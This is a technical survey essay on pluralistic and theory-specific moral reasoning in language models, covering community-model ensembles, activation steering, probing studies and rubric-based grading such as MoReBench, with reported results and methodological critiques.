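*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes a more refined threshold for AI systems with built-in prohibitions on acts such as killing. The system calculates how much each option is expected to violate its duties, rounds the result, and uses expected value to break ties. Suppose a lie counts as −1 and the system rounds to the nearest 0.1. A remark with a 4% chance of being a lie scores −0.04, which rounds to zero, so the system decides whether to make it based on its benefits. Two such remarks together score −0.08, which rounds to −0.1, so the system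 would reject the pair even though it could allow each one separately. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the system has taken some risk, so that it can't split a forbidden act into many small permitted ones.

He also argues that no one could describe this system as maximising expected value. In his example, Ronnie aims a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, with one chamber loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills Amber but prevents many other deaths. Otherwise, pulling it only frightens her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If he knew whether the loaded chamber was next, he should not pull the trigger either way. Because he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and he should pull it for the chance of saving many people. An agent that maximised expected value would never reverse its choice in this way.

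Barrington thinks the reversal is acceptable, but the example would trouble many absolutists. Smith proposes ignoring only risks that would be abnormal, not those that are merely improbable. Stefánsson, who considers lexical orderings as a model of the precautionary principle, argues that they either allow cyclic choices, lead to paralysis, or give enormous importance to the smallest possible difference in value. A model asked for an absolutist's verdict on a risky act would have to choose among these positions, and should say which one it used.

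### Filtering responses first

Developers could also apply a rule as a hard constraint. The program would discard every response that breaks the rule, then choose the closest of the rest. This would be easy to add to few-shot comparative regression, which already uses a separate formula to choose the response. But the program could enforce the rule reliably only if the scores were accurate, and scores that pick the right response 59% of the time are not nearly accurate enough. The program would also need instructions for when every response breaks some rule.

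The constraint also leaves the hardest part of the reasoning to whoever does the scoring. A Kantian has to work out whether staying silent about a diagnosis the patient hasn't asked about deceives her. The scorer has to answer that question before applying the filter, and the answer is what a user who asks for a Kantian's reasoning wants to read.

Even utilitarianism, which permits every trade-off, is hard to express as a list of value strengths. A model told to value benevolence at +2 may write warmly about helping people without adding up their welfare.

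### Using value strengths for people

Numerical profiles are better suited to describing people, most of whom hold many values and compromise between them. Kim and colleagues built profiles of 22 demographic groups from 5% of the OpinionQA survey data and used them to predict each group's most common answers. Compared with naming the group, the profiles modestly raised average accuracy, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and by two to three points for two other models.

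Some people also have absolute commitments. Two nurses might give the same answers to a values questionnaire, even though one would never take part in an assisted death and the other would consider it in an extreme case. A model advising them would therefore also need to know what each would refuse to do regardless of the benefit.

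## Ensembles of community models

Instead of choosing the numbers in a value profile, a developer can train a small language model on a community's own writing to capture its outlook, then give that model's output to a larger model. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design. It suits closed models such as ChatGPT, because outsiders can't retrain them but can add text to their prompts. If a community is missing, a developer can train a small model for it without changing the others.

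### How the models work together

Let *x* be the user's input, *a* the requested attribute, *M* the main model and *c*₁ to *c*ₖ the community models. The system answers a steerable request in three steps:

1. Each community model writes a comment on the input, *m*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ(*x*).
2. The main model reads the comments and picks the one that best reflects the attribute, *m* = select({*m*₁, …, *m*ₖ} | *M*, *x*, *a*).
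3. The main model answers with that comment in its prompt, *y* = *M*(*x* | *m*, *a*).

For Overton pluralism, the main model summarises all the comments. For distributional pluralism, it answers once per comment, and the system averages the resulting probabilities.

Feng and colleagues made six community models by fine-tuning copies of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose assistant, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. The models were trained only to continue existing text, so nobody had to label any answers.

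The paper prints six comments on taking down 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. One community model wrote that a private platform's owners may remove whatever they consider harmful. Another wrote that shutting a forum would violate the free speech principles behind all democratic societies, and another that hate speech on the site gives police and technology companies reason to act. If asked about the value of free speech, the main model would probably pick the comment about democratic societies and answer that free speech counts against taking the site down. It would probably pick the comment about hate speech if asked about safety, and answer that safety counts in favor of taking the site down.

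### The 2024 results

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the value questions in Value Kaleidoscope and the questions about demographic groups in OpinionQA.

| Method | ChatGPT: values | ChatGPT: groups | Llama 2 13B: values | Llama 2 13B: groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 60.0 | 53.1 | 21.0 | 44.8 |
| Prompt asking for diverse views | 65.9 | 48.9 | 27.9 | 45.6 |
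| One community model, chosen by its description | 45.5 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 40.3 |
| Modular Pluralism | 73.0 | 56.4 | 52.2 | 50.8 |

ChatGPT gained 13 points on values with the community models, but almost all of the gain came from "either" cases, where a value could count both ways. When Feng and colleagues left those cases out, the community models raised ChatGPT's accuracy only from 84.0% to 85.5%. The models' comments did little to help it tell support from opposition.

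On OpinionQA, ChatGPT improved most for political parties, from 45.7% to 54.0%, and least for religious groups, from 54.6% to 55.9%. One would expect this from community models trained on political media, and it is some evidence that the choice of training texts matters.

The prompting baseline was weak, though. It used an instruction to reflect "diverse values and perspectives", which is odd for a task that requires a single perspective. A plain instruction to answer from the requested standpoint might have done better.

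### Adding a missing community

Feng and colleagues also trained community models on descriptions of the cultures of different continents. They added either the Asian or the African model to the original six and compared the distribution of the system's answers with that of answers in national opinion surveys. Adding the Asian model reduced the distance between the two distributions by an average of 5.2% for Japan and India, and adding the African model reduced it by an average of 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. Results for other countries stayed about the same.

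These improvements are modest, and they concern distributional pluralism, where the system averages over every community model and a new one always has some influence. But when a request is steerable, a new community model has no effect unless the main model picks its comment. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adding, say, a Shafi'i model would improve answers to requests for a Shafi'i view.

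### A health benchmark with the opposite result

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the same community models on health questions. It used a language model to filter existing datasets for contested health topics such as vaccination and end-of-life care. Human annotators agreed that about 80% of a sample concerned health. The steerable part has 11,952 value questions from Value Kaleidoscope and 3,388 survey questions from OpinionQA.

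The next table compares accuracy on value questions for the six main models that both teams tested. Both teams ran Llama 2 70B on only a fifth of the questions.

| Main model | Original test: alone | Original test: with community models | VITAL: alone | VITAL: with community models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.2 | 48.3 | 34.3 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 35.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 30.5 | 63.8 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
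| Gemma 7B | 36.0 | 46.2 | 48.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.9 | 63.3 | 67.7 | 41.8 |
| ChatGPT | 60.0 | 73.0 | 65.6 | 47.0 |

The community models helped all six models in the original test, but in VITAL they made three of the six worse and lowered ChatGPT's score by almost 19 points. A one-line instruction to reflect the specified value raised ChatGPT's score to 69.8%, its best result on these questions.

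Shetty and colleagues attribute much of the failure to gaps in the community models' knowledge of health. For "donating a kidney when i have only one", none of the comments mentioned autonomy or religious belief. But the value questions in both tests come from the same dataset, and ChatGPT's unaided scores were similar, so the health topic alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Differences in set-up may have contributed. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) reran the original system on 1,000 of its own steerable test cases, with Llama 2 13B as the main model. The system got 34.5% right, while the original paper reported about 50% on the full set.

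The strength of the main model also seems to matter. VITAL tested eight main models, and the community models helped only the three from the Llama 2 family, each of which scored below 35% unaided. Qwen2.5 14B, the strongest of the eight on value questions, fell from 72.1% to 58.2% with their comments. A capable model that relies on a comment from a 7-billion-parameter model can repeat its mistakes. All eight are now far behind the best available models, so the same small community models would probably harm a current model even more.

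### Personas in place of trained models

None of the 2024 baselines had the original Mistral, without community training, write the six comments. The gains might therefore have come from giving the main model more text to consider, regardless of which community it came from.

Shetty and colleagues ran a similar control by assigning health-related roles, such as a patient or a community health worker, to copies of Mistral that hadn't been trained on community texts. Comments from six roles covered 44.2% of the values relevant to a case, compared with 47.8% for the six trained community models. Comments from ten roles covered 49.4%. Training on community texts added very little breadth. The researchers didn't measure whether the comments represented any one standpoint faithfully.

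Zhong and colleagues developed the idea into a system called EthosAgents. For each case, a language model generates six personas, each with a name, core value, ethical framework, right or duty, emotion and stakeholder role. One persona is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing, reasons as a utilitarian and has a duty to reduce harm to the population. A second model writes a comment for each persona, and the main model then selects one as before. For a case about refusing a COVID-19 vaccine for political reasons, the personas included a utilitarian, a libertarian and a care ethicist, whereas Modular Pluralism produced a general answer about individual choice.

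With ChatGPT as the main model, EthosAgents scored 64.8% on VITAL's steerable questions, well above Modular Pluralism's average of 47–48%. But Zhong and colleagues didn't compare EthosAgents with prompting alone. In Shetty and colleagues' results, ChatGPT averaged 64% or 67% with the one-line instruction, depending on whether the sets of value and survey questions are weighted equally or by size. The six invented personas in EthosAgents may therefore have added nothing beyond what that instruction achieves.

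The quality of the comments made a much larger difference. On the survey questions, ChatGPT scored 49.9% when the small Qwen2.5 7B wrote the personas' comments and 74.0% when the much larger DeepSeek-V3 wrote them. Although each persona is labeled with an ethical framework, VITAL's questions are about values and demographic groups, so the scores don't show whether the "utilitarian" persona argues as a utilitarian would.

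### The selection bottleneck

Whether the commentators are trained or invented, they can influence a steerable answer only through the one comment that the main model picks. Suppose a user asks what a Kantian would advise a doctor whose patient's family wants to hide a terminal diagnosis from her. One comment cites the hospital's disclosure policy. Another argues that deceiving the patient takes decisions about her remaining life away from her. A main model that equates Kantianism with obeying rules would pick the comment about policy, however good the other was. Its default values could also affect the choice, for instance by leading it to favour whichever comment spares the most distress.

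The best reason to expect selection to work is that recognising a good Kantian argument may be easier than writing one. Feng and colleagues' results give this some support. Accuracy was 73.0% when ChatGPT read the community models' comments before choosing, and 45.5% when it chose a model by description. However, the prompts also differed, since only the full system's prompt included an instruction to comment with respect to the requested value.

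In another, less encouraging experiment, they combined the six political models with the continental ones. This raised ChatGPT's accuracy on values from 73.0% to 78.3%, but its error score on OpinionQA also rose, from 0.35 to 0.47, even though the original six comments were still available. A selector that reliably found the best comment would not have done worse with more comments to choose from.

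It is unclear how much the main model's own politics affect the choice. When the main models summarised all six comments, Feng and colleagues found no significant bias against the left, centre or right. Shetty and colleagues found that the order of the comments influenced the summary. Neither team reports a similar check on selection, though it would be simple to shuffle the comments and ask again.

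The selection prompt also has no option for "none of these". The six political models include no Shafi'i jurist, but if a user asked for a Shafi'i view, the main model would still pick a comment and answer from it. The user could not tell that the answer used nothing from a Shafi'i model. Developers could add the missing option and name the chosen community model in the reply.

Even a well-chosen comment may be lost in the final step, when the main model writes the answer in its own words. In the summarising mode, only 51.2% of the comments were reflected anywhere in the final text, and 33.8% of the text's sentences contained material found in none of the comments. For example, in a summary about putting an injured animal out of its misery, the main model added that some people believe all living creatures have a right to live. That addition is useful in a survey of opinion, but in an answer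 requested from an act utilitarian it would introduce a premise that act utilitarianism rejects. Feng and colleagues give no such figures for steerable answers.

### Public writing and moral reasoning

A community model learns to predict the next word of its community's texts. It picks up their subjects, vocabulary and usual conclusions, but it learns the reasoning only where the writers state it. People often leave out their premises when they write for readers who already agree with them. At worst, the model reproduces the group's stock phrases. Wu and Bodhwani add that people choose whether to post in a political forum, so those who do may not be typical of those who share its politics.

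The comments that Feng and colleagues print suggest a different problem: the training barely changed the models. On the injured animal, all six accept euthanasia in at least some cases and recommend compassion or caution in similarly careful prose. A reader would struggle to guess which models were trained on texts from the left and which on texts from the right. Each model began as the same assistant and was trained for a single pass on its community's texts at a low learning rate, so the assistant's habits may have survived.

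Some traditions write down their reasoning, as in works of Islamic law that set out the evidence for each ruling, or a philosopher's replies to critics. Such texts would give a community model much better material than news articles. The model would still have to apply that reasoning to new cases. None of these experiments used a community model trained on law or moral philosophy.

### Adapters inside one model

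Developers can also put the specialised parts inside a single model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. *CuMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama eight adapters and trained a router to choose two at a time. The router uses both the text and a description of the user, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". On questions from the World Values Survey, this system was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the same Llama with all its weights fine-tuned.

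Sun and colleagues argue that conflicting examples pull a single set of weights in opposite directions, so the model learns an average that represents nobody. The improvement fits this explanation, but their proof concerns a simplified model that has to represent everyone with one single-peaked distribution. A model trained with the requested perspective in its input doesn't have that restriction.

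Routing replaces the main model's explicit choice of a comment with a choice learned from data. This choice is harder to inspect because the adapters develop during training and don't correspond to named communities, so a developer can't identify a Buddhist adapter and ask Buddhists to check it. The router also works from demographic descriptions, so like any method that uses demographic labels, it has difficulty when a user wants a particular theory or school.

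Training a separate adapter for each value keeps each adapter labeled with its value. *MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) merged such adapters for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and the result beat single-model baselines on average. But merging can undo some of the separation. *Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* warns that changing one value's contribution can unintentionally shift others. *VISPA* (2026) uses no trained community models and instead produces the comments through activation steering.

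### Modularity against accuracy

With Llama 3 8B as the main model, Modular Pluralism scored 63.3% on Value Kaleidoscope, while direct training brought the same Llama to as much as 81%. Part of the gap arises because the directly trained model learned from thousands of the dataset's labels and was then tested on more of the same kind, while the community models had seen none of them. A small religious school may not have thousands of labelled cases to train on, but it does have its books.

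Feng and colleagues estimate that running six community models adds about 10% to the computation of a main model with 405 billion parameters. For steerable requests they estimate 1.7%, reasoning that only one community model has to run, but their selection step needs comments from all six.

Direct training has much stronger evidence behind it when labelled answers exist. Without them, VITAL suggests trying a plain instruction to a strong model before building an ensemble. The remaining case for community models is more about control than accuracy. A religious body could train its own model, publish the list of texts it used, and correct the model without a technology company's help. A user who wanted that body's view could choose its model by name and read the comment unedited, avoiding both the selection and rewriting steps. The answer would depend on how well that one model reasons, so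 the body would need to start from a much stronger model than a 7-billion-parameter Mistral.

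## Steering through a model's internal activations

Activation steering changes the numbers inside the main model while it writes, rather than adding text to its prompt as a community model does. This requires access to the main model's weights.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, which researchers call the hidden state, *h*. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. To build a Kantian steering vector, a developer gives the model a set of moral cases, each one twice. One prompt includes an instruction to apply Kantian ethics, and the other asks only for a decision and reasons. The developer records the hidden state at the end of each prompt, subtracts the neutral one from the Kantian one, and averages the differences:

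*v* = average over the cases of (*h* with the framework instruction − *h* with the neutral instruction)

The developer can then pose a new case with the neutral instruction and add the vector at a chosen layer as the model writes, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. If one of the 4,096 numbers averages 0.3 with the Kantian instruction and 0.1 without it, the matching entry in *v* is 0.2, and steering with α = 2 adds 0.4 to that number.

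The average difference in activations reflects everything that distinguishes the two instructions. The Kantian instruction requires the model to use a theory, which the neutral one doesn't, and specifies that the theory be Kant's. Calling the result a "Kantian vector" assumes that the answers change because the theory is Kant's, rather than because the model is using a theory at all.

### Steering towards values

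*VISPA* replaces the trained community models that write comments in Modular Pluralism with a steered model. It has steering vectors for 31 values, including benevolence, karma, deontology and utilitarianism. A classifier picks the six values most relevant to the input, and the steered model writes a comment for each.

The vectors come from pairs of texts about the same scenario, one expressing the value and one opposing it. In the default version, the system also trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden state whether a text expresses the value. For each input, the system uses the smallest α that makes the probe confident enough.

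When a steered Llama 3 8B wrote the comments, accuracy on VITAL's value questions rose from 19.8% to 41.5% for Llama 2 13B and from 65.6% to 68.7% for ChatGPT. But it fell from 72.1% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5 14B and from 72.5% to 63.1% for the newer Gemma 3 12B. The trained community models had the same problem with stronger main models.

These scores also provide little evidence about moral theories, because deontology was among the six selected values for only 2.5% of the steerable questions, and utilitarianism for 10.6%.

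### Steering between moral theories

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tried to control how far a model reasons as a utilitarian or a deontologist. They used three older chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They looked for layers in which the same attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carry information about both theories, but the processing units that come next differ between the theories. To favour utilitarianism, they blocked the signal from the shared heads to the units associated only with deontology.

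A second stage allows intermediate settings. The user chooses weights *w*ᵤ for utilitarianism and *w*ₐ for deontology that add up to 1. At each of these layers, the method has a direction **u** for utilitarianism and **d** for deontology. It makes the smallest change to *h* that satisfies

*k*(**d** − **u**) · *h* = log(*w*ₐ / *w*ᵤ)

where *k* is a fixed scaling factor. With equal weights the right-hand side is 0, so the hidden state favours neither direction. With 80% deontology it is log 4, or about 1.39, which moves the state towards **d**.

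On 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, Llama 2 stayed within 5 percentage points of the requested share of utilitarianism at all 11 settings. In the first stage, blocking the deontological units raised the utilitarian share from 62% to 84% in Llama 2 but lowered it from 81% to 61% in Vicuna, another of the three models.

These shares measure which theory the model names. The prompt told the model to begin its reason with "From a", followed by deontology or utilitarianism, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two names at that point. They had selected the processing units by how well those units matched the first token of each name, so the method may partly control the word itself. People read 100 answers from each of two models and judged that the justification matched the named theory in 81% of Llama 2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's.

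In a further test, Llama 2 chose between two principles labelled A and B, one protecting rights and the other maximising welfare. Its choices followed the weights closely, so the effect extends beyond the theories' names. But choosing a principle is much easier than applying it to a case.

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether an act was acceptable, either given a social rule or considering the effects on those involved. Shi found one direction in the hidden states that tracked which framing was used and another, almost unrelated to it, that tracked whether the act was acceptable.

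Steering Qwen2.5 7B along the framing direction typically changed the odds of answering "acceptable" by a factor of about 5.5, compared with about 2 for two random vectors. Shi also wrote ten scenarios in which the two framings have opposite correct answers. Steering raised the number of correct answers under the rule framing from four to seven and left the number under the other framing at eight. Three extra correct answers are weak evidence, especially since the same steering made the model more likely to accept acts of every kind.

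Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to a style of moral question, not that they have adopted a moral theory. On 32 newly worded questions, a probe identified the framing 59% of the time, while a simple keyword search identified it 75% of the time.

### What probes find

Steering a model towards one moral theory would be more plausible if its hidden states represented each theory separately. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) trained probes on five parts of the ETHICS benchmark in six models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on deontology was right about 67% of the time on virtue ethics, but one trained on common-sense morality was right only 51% of the time on justice. If the models represented ethics as a single scale from good to bad, all the probes should have transferred about equally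 well.

Later checks by the same team weakened this conclusion. Rewording a scenario without changing its meaning often changed a probe's prediction, so the probes were partly detecting the benchmark's phrasing. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B, but did not make its ethical judgments more accurate.

Other studies suggest that moral concepts share much of their representation. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), probes for different moral foundations had a common component about 20 times as large as the one in a matched set of non-moral concepts. That component may reflect emotion rather than morality, since moral statements tend to be emotionally charged. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along directions for moral foundations reliably shifts a model's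 moral outputs, but a shared component could also produce such shifts. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* studied six moral systems in 13 models and found a separate direction for each system, but the directions could substitute for one another when researchers used them to change the models' judgments.

### The competing theory as a control

Xu and Sun built their test around comparing the effects of steering vectors for different moral frameworks. If a Kantian vector and a utilitarian vector both raise an answer's Kantian score by 0.2, the Kantian vector has probably just increased ethical reasoning in general, even if a random vector of the same length has no effect.

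The researchers made vectors for Kantian ethics and act utilitarianism in three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. The cases came from MoReBench and MoralChoice, another set of dilemmas. They computed each vector at layer 20 of 32 from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt defining the theory and on a neutral prompt, then tested it on new cases.

An LLM judge, Qwen3.5 27B, scored every answer for both theories. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three criteria: using the theory's standard, applying it to the case, and resting the conclusion on it. Xu and Sun divided the total by 6 to get a score from 0 to 1. If *K* is the Kantian score and *U* the utilitarian score, the specificity of a pair of vectors is

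½ [(*K* under the Kantian vector − *K* under the utilitarian vector) + (*U* under the utilitarian vector − *U* under the Kantian vector)]

Averaging the two differences keeps one vector's greater overall strength from counting as specificity. If the Kantian vector raised both scores by 0.1 more than the utilitarian vector did, the first difference would be +0.1 and the second −0.1, giving a specificity of zero.

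A result near zero could also come from a study too small to detect a real difference, so Xu and Sun used an equivalence test. They decided in advance that a specificity below 1/12 (0.083), or half a rubric point, would be too small to be useful. They checked whether the upper end of the plausible range, a one-sided 95% bound, was below that margin. The table shows the results for the main type of vector at the higher of the two strengths tested, over 32 new cases.

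| Model | Specificity of prompting by name | Specificity of the vectors | Upper bound for the vectors | Identical answers from the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

Naming a theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered the other's. The vectors for either theory moved both scores in much the same way. On the first eight cases, Xu and Sun also tried two other ways of computing the vectors and a lower steering strength, and every combination stayed below the margin.

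In one case, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either talk to the student and follow school policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo recommended talking to the student, because falsifying evidence is dishonest and could harm an innocent student. The judge scored this answer 0.83 for both Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. When the prompt named Kantian ethics, the Kantian score rose to 1 and the utilitarian score fell to 0. With either steering vector, both scores stayed at 0.83, and the two steered answers differed by only a few phrases.

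An unsteered score of 0.83 leaves little room for improvement, which could hide a vector's effect. But the scores from the second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, were lower and supported the same conclusion about the main vectors in every model.

### What the two vectors share

Any two vectors can be split into a shared part and a part that separates them:

*v* for Kantian ethics = *s* + *d*

*v* for utilitarianism = *s* − *d*

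Here *s* is half the sum of the two vectors and *d* is half their difference. If both vectors have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is *c*, the squared length of *d* is (1 − *c*)/2. The cosine was between 0.85 and 0.90 in the three models, so *d* made up 5 to 8% of each vector's squared length, and steering with either vector mostly adds *s*.

The shared part seems to represent a request to apply some framework. It pointed in nearly the same direction as a vector built from an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework, and was less similar to one built from a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the definitions. Vectors for virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism also contained it. The shared part of an economic and a legal perspective was similar to it too (a cosine of about 0.7), so it isn't specific to ethics.

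One possible remedy is to discard *s* and steer with *d* alone. When *d* was scaled to the size of the difference the instructions themselves produce, this recovered about 10% of the effect of prompting, no more than a random direction did. Stronger steering recovered 25% to 40%, but at still higher strengths the answers became less coherent or less accurate about the facts of the case.

Xu and Sun also replaced the hidden state of the last prompt token, at every layer, with the state it would have had if the prompt had defined the theory. The model's next-token predictions then matched those of the prompted model, but its full answers recovered at most a tenth of the effect of prompting. This is probably because the steered model, unlike the prompted one, had no instruction tokens to attend to as it wrote.

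### Tone as a comparison

To check that a vector could pass the test, Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which had much less in common (a cosine of 0.2 to 0.5). At twice their natural strength, the tone vectors had a specificity of 0.28 in Llama, 0.22 in OLMo and 0.28 in Qwen, all well above the margin. The vectors for the moral theories scored 0.06, 0.14 and 0.05 in the same models at the same relative strength.

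The comparison is clearest in Llama and Qwen. OLMo's 0.14 is above the margin, but both of its vectors lowered the utilitarian score, though the Kantian vector lowered it more, and the quality of the answers fell.

### How far the result extends

The three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the theories better. Only the main configuration was tested on all 32 cases; most of the other experiments used eight. The experiments also covered only two theories, Kantian ethics and act utilitarianism, and a pair with less in common might produce more distinct vectors.

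Another weakness is that no human graded the answers. The correlation between the two judges' Kantian scores was only 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for their utilitarian scores. A poor measure of Kantian reasoning could miss a real effect. However, the same measure easily detected the effect of prompting, and two identical answers have the same Kantian content whoever grades them.

Weak steering explains part of the result. The highest strength in the main experiment was only a sixth to a half of the natural strength, and many of Qwen's identical answers were the ones it gave without steering. At natural strength or above, a few pairs of vectors passed the margin, but only slightly. One of them, at layer 26 in Llama, had a specificity of 0.09.

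Xu and Sun tested a direction between the two theories similar to the one in *Where Paths Split*, but at a single layer, where it recovered about a tenth of the effect of prompting. They didn't rerun the full method, which blocks signals and adjusts many layers at once and might do better. To find out, researchers would need to let that paper's models answer freely and score each answer for both theories.

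### Claims tested only against random vectors

A random vector shows the effect of disturbing a model's hidden states without targeting any value. If a named vector has a larger effect, its direction matters, but the extra effect could come from the part it shares with other named vectors. Shi's comparison with two random vectors has this limitation, as does the one in *VISPA*, which includes only answers that summarise several values. With Llama 2 7B as the main model, answers steered with named vectors covered 36% of the relevant values, compared with 22% for random vectors. The named vectors could have produced some of that gain by making the model discuss values more, regardless of which values.

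A vector can also pass the usual checks and still not work. On four development cases, three of Xu and Sun's vectors raised their own theories' scores by about 0.1 each, beat random vectors and kept the answers coherent. On new cases, all three slightly lowered those scores.

*VISPA* could add the missing control by answering the same steerable questions with the vector for a different value. This would take little extra work, because a system with vectors for many values already has the ones it needs. If accuracy hardly changed, the requested value's vector would not be what produced the correct answers.

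## Grading the application of an ethical theory

Suppose a model has to say what an act utilitarian would advise the doctor whose patient's family wants to hide a terminal diagnosis from her. A grader can check four things:

- the verdict, such as telling the patient
- the considerations raised, such as the family's burden of keeping the secret
- the validity of the steps from those considerations to the verdict
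- consistency, meaning that the answer changes when the case changes in a way that matters to the theory, and otherwise stays the same

Grading the verdict is easiest but least informative, because several theories can recommend the same action. Checking whether an answer mentions the relevant considerations is also easy, but an answer can list them all without using them to reach its verdict. Checking the reasoning steps requires someone who knows the theory. Testing consistency requires several versions of each case, but it can reveal that a model has learned to imitate a theory's answers without learning what they depend on.

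*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one graded the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, often from crowdworkers. Only 28 papers assessed consistency, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. Thirteen tested steerability, but they had no standard way of measuring it. None checked whether a model's stated justification was the real basis of its verdict.

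### Expert rubrics for five theories

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is designed to grade a model's reasoning. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for an essential point, and was reviewed by a second expert. A summary also titled *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) acknowledges that most of the experts came from Western countries.

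A separate part, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism. The experts wrote its criteria for reasoning strictly within the given theory. The prompt names the theory and defines it in a paragraph, so the test mainly measures whether a model can apply a definition. Some definitions are loose. In the one for "Benthamite" act utilitarianism, wellbeing can mean happiness, satisfied preferences or fulfilled needs, whereas Jeremy Bentham counted pleasure and pain.

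An LLM judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120b, reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion, replying only yes or no.

Rubrics like the following published one from the main benchmark measure the considerations an answer raises much better than the validity of its steps. In the scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has to decide whether to push on for the sake of medical research, although a climber called Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness. Seven of the rubric's 20 criteria belong to the category "logical process". Four of these seven begin with "considers that", as in considering that turning back would jeopardize grant funding. Those four check whether the answer mentions a point, not whether the point supports the conclusion. Only two of the 20 criteria concern the link between the reasoning and the conclusion. Another criterion gives two points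 for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, although the scenario describes him as the most reliable one.

### How the score works

Let *p*ⱼ be the weight of criterion *j*, and let *r*ⱼ be 1 if the answer satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a case is

score = 100 × (sum of |*p*ⱼ| × *r*ⱼ) / (sum of |*p*ⱼ|)

An answer satisfies a positive criterion by making the point and a negative one by avoiding the fault. The formula printed in the paper sets *r* to 1 or −1, which would produce scores from −100 to 100, but in the paper's own description the worst possible answer scores 0. The formula also doesn't match the results. GPT-5's reasoning satisfied about 59% of the criteria on the main benchmark and scored 61.3, while the printed formula would have given it around 23. Scoring from 0 to 100 ranks answers in the same order, so the slip affects only how to read the scores.

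Here is an invented rubric for the act utilitarian's advice to the doctor:

- estimates the effects on the patient (+3)
- counts the family's burden (+3)
- considers the chance that she finds out (+2)
- admits that the estimates are uncertain (+1)
- rests the conclusion on the patient's rights (−3)

The weights add up to 12, ignoring the minus sign. An answer that leaves out the family and rests its conclusion on the patient's rights satisfies the first, third and fourth criteria, so it earns 6 of the 12 points and scores 50. Adding a sentence about the family's burden would raise the score to 75, though the conclusion would still come from a different moral theory. A blank answer would score 25 because it doesn't contain the fault.

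Other formulas give the same answer a lower score. HealthBench, the medical benchmark on which Chiu and colleagues modelled theirs, subtracts the weight of any faults and divides by the positive weights alone, which gives (6 − 3)/9, or 33%. HealthBench raises negative scores to zero, so an answer with no good points scores zero whether or not it has faults. Chiu and colleagues changed the formula to separate these cases. The reward that Zhang, Liu and colleagues used to train models on MoReBench's rubrics would give the answer −0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1.

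A real rubric has more criteria, so a grave fault lowers the score even less. In the Himalayan case the weights add up to 51. An answer that recommends leaving the sick climber behind gets −3 for that, but it would still score 94 if it satisfied everything else. The experts' instructions reserve −3 for errors as severe as making a response actively harmful or completely invalidating its reasoning. A weighted sum can't express that severity, for the same reason that finite weights can't express an absolute prohibition. A grader could instead cap the score of any answer that has such a fault. When a user asks for reasoning within a theory, resting the conclusion on a rival theory should be one of those faults.

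Longer answers also have more chances to satisfy criteria. To correct for this, Chiu and colleagues report a second score, which is the first divided by the model's average answer length in thousands of characters. The correction is crude. On the theory questions, Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest uncorrected score of the 14 models and the highest corrected one.

### What the scores mean

The table gives the average uncorrected scores of 14 models from 2025. Chiu and colleagues graded the models' thinking traces (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) separately from their final answers.

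| Theory | Thinking traces: average | Thinking traces: range | Final answers: average | Final answers: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | 44.6–75.4 | 77.4 | 70.4–81.3 |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 33.3–79.0 | 76.0 | 66.4–81.8 |
| Contractualism | 62.6 | 41.3–72.0 | 73.1 | 62.9–79.4 |
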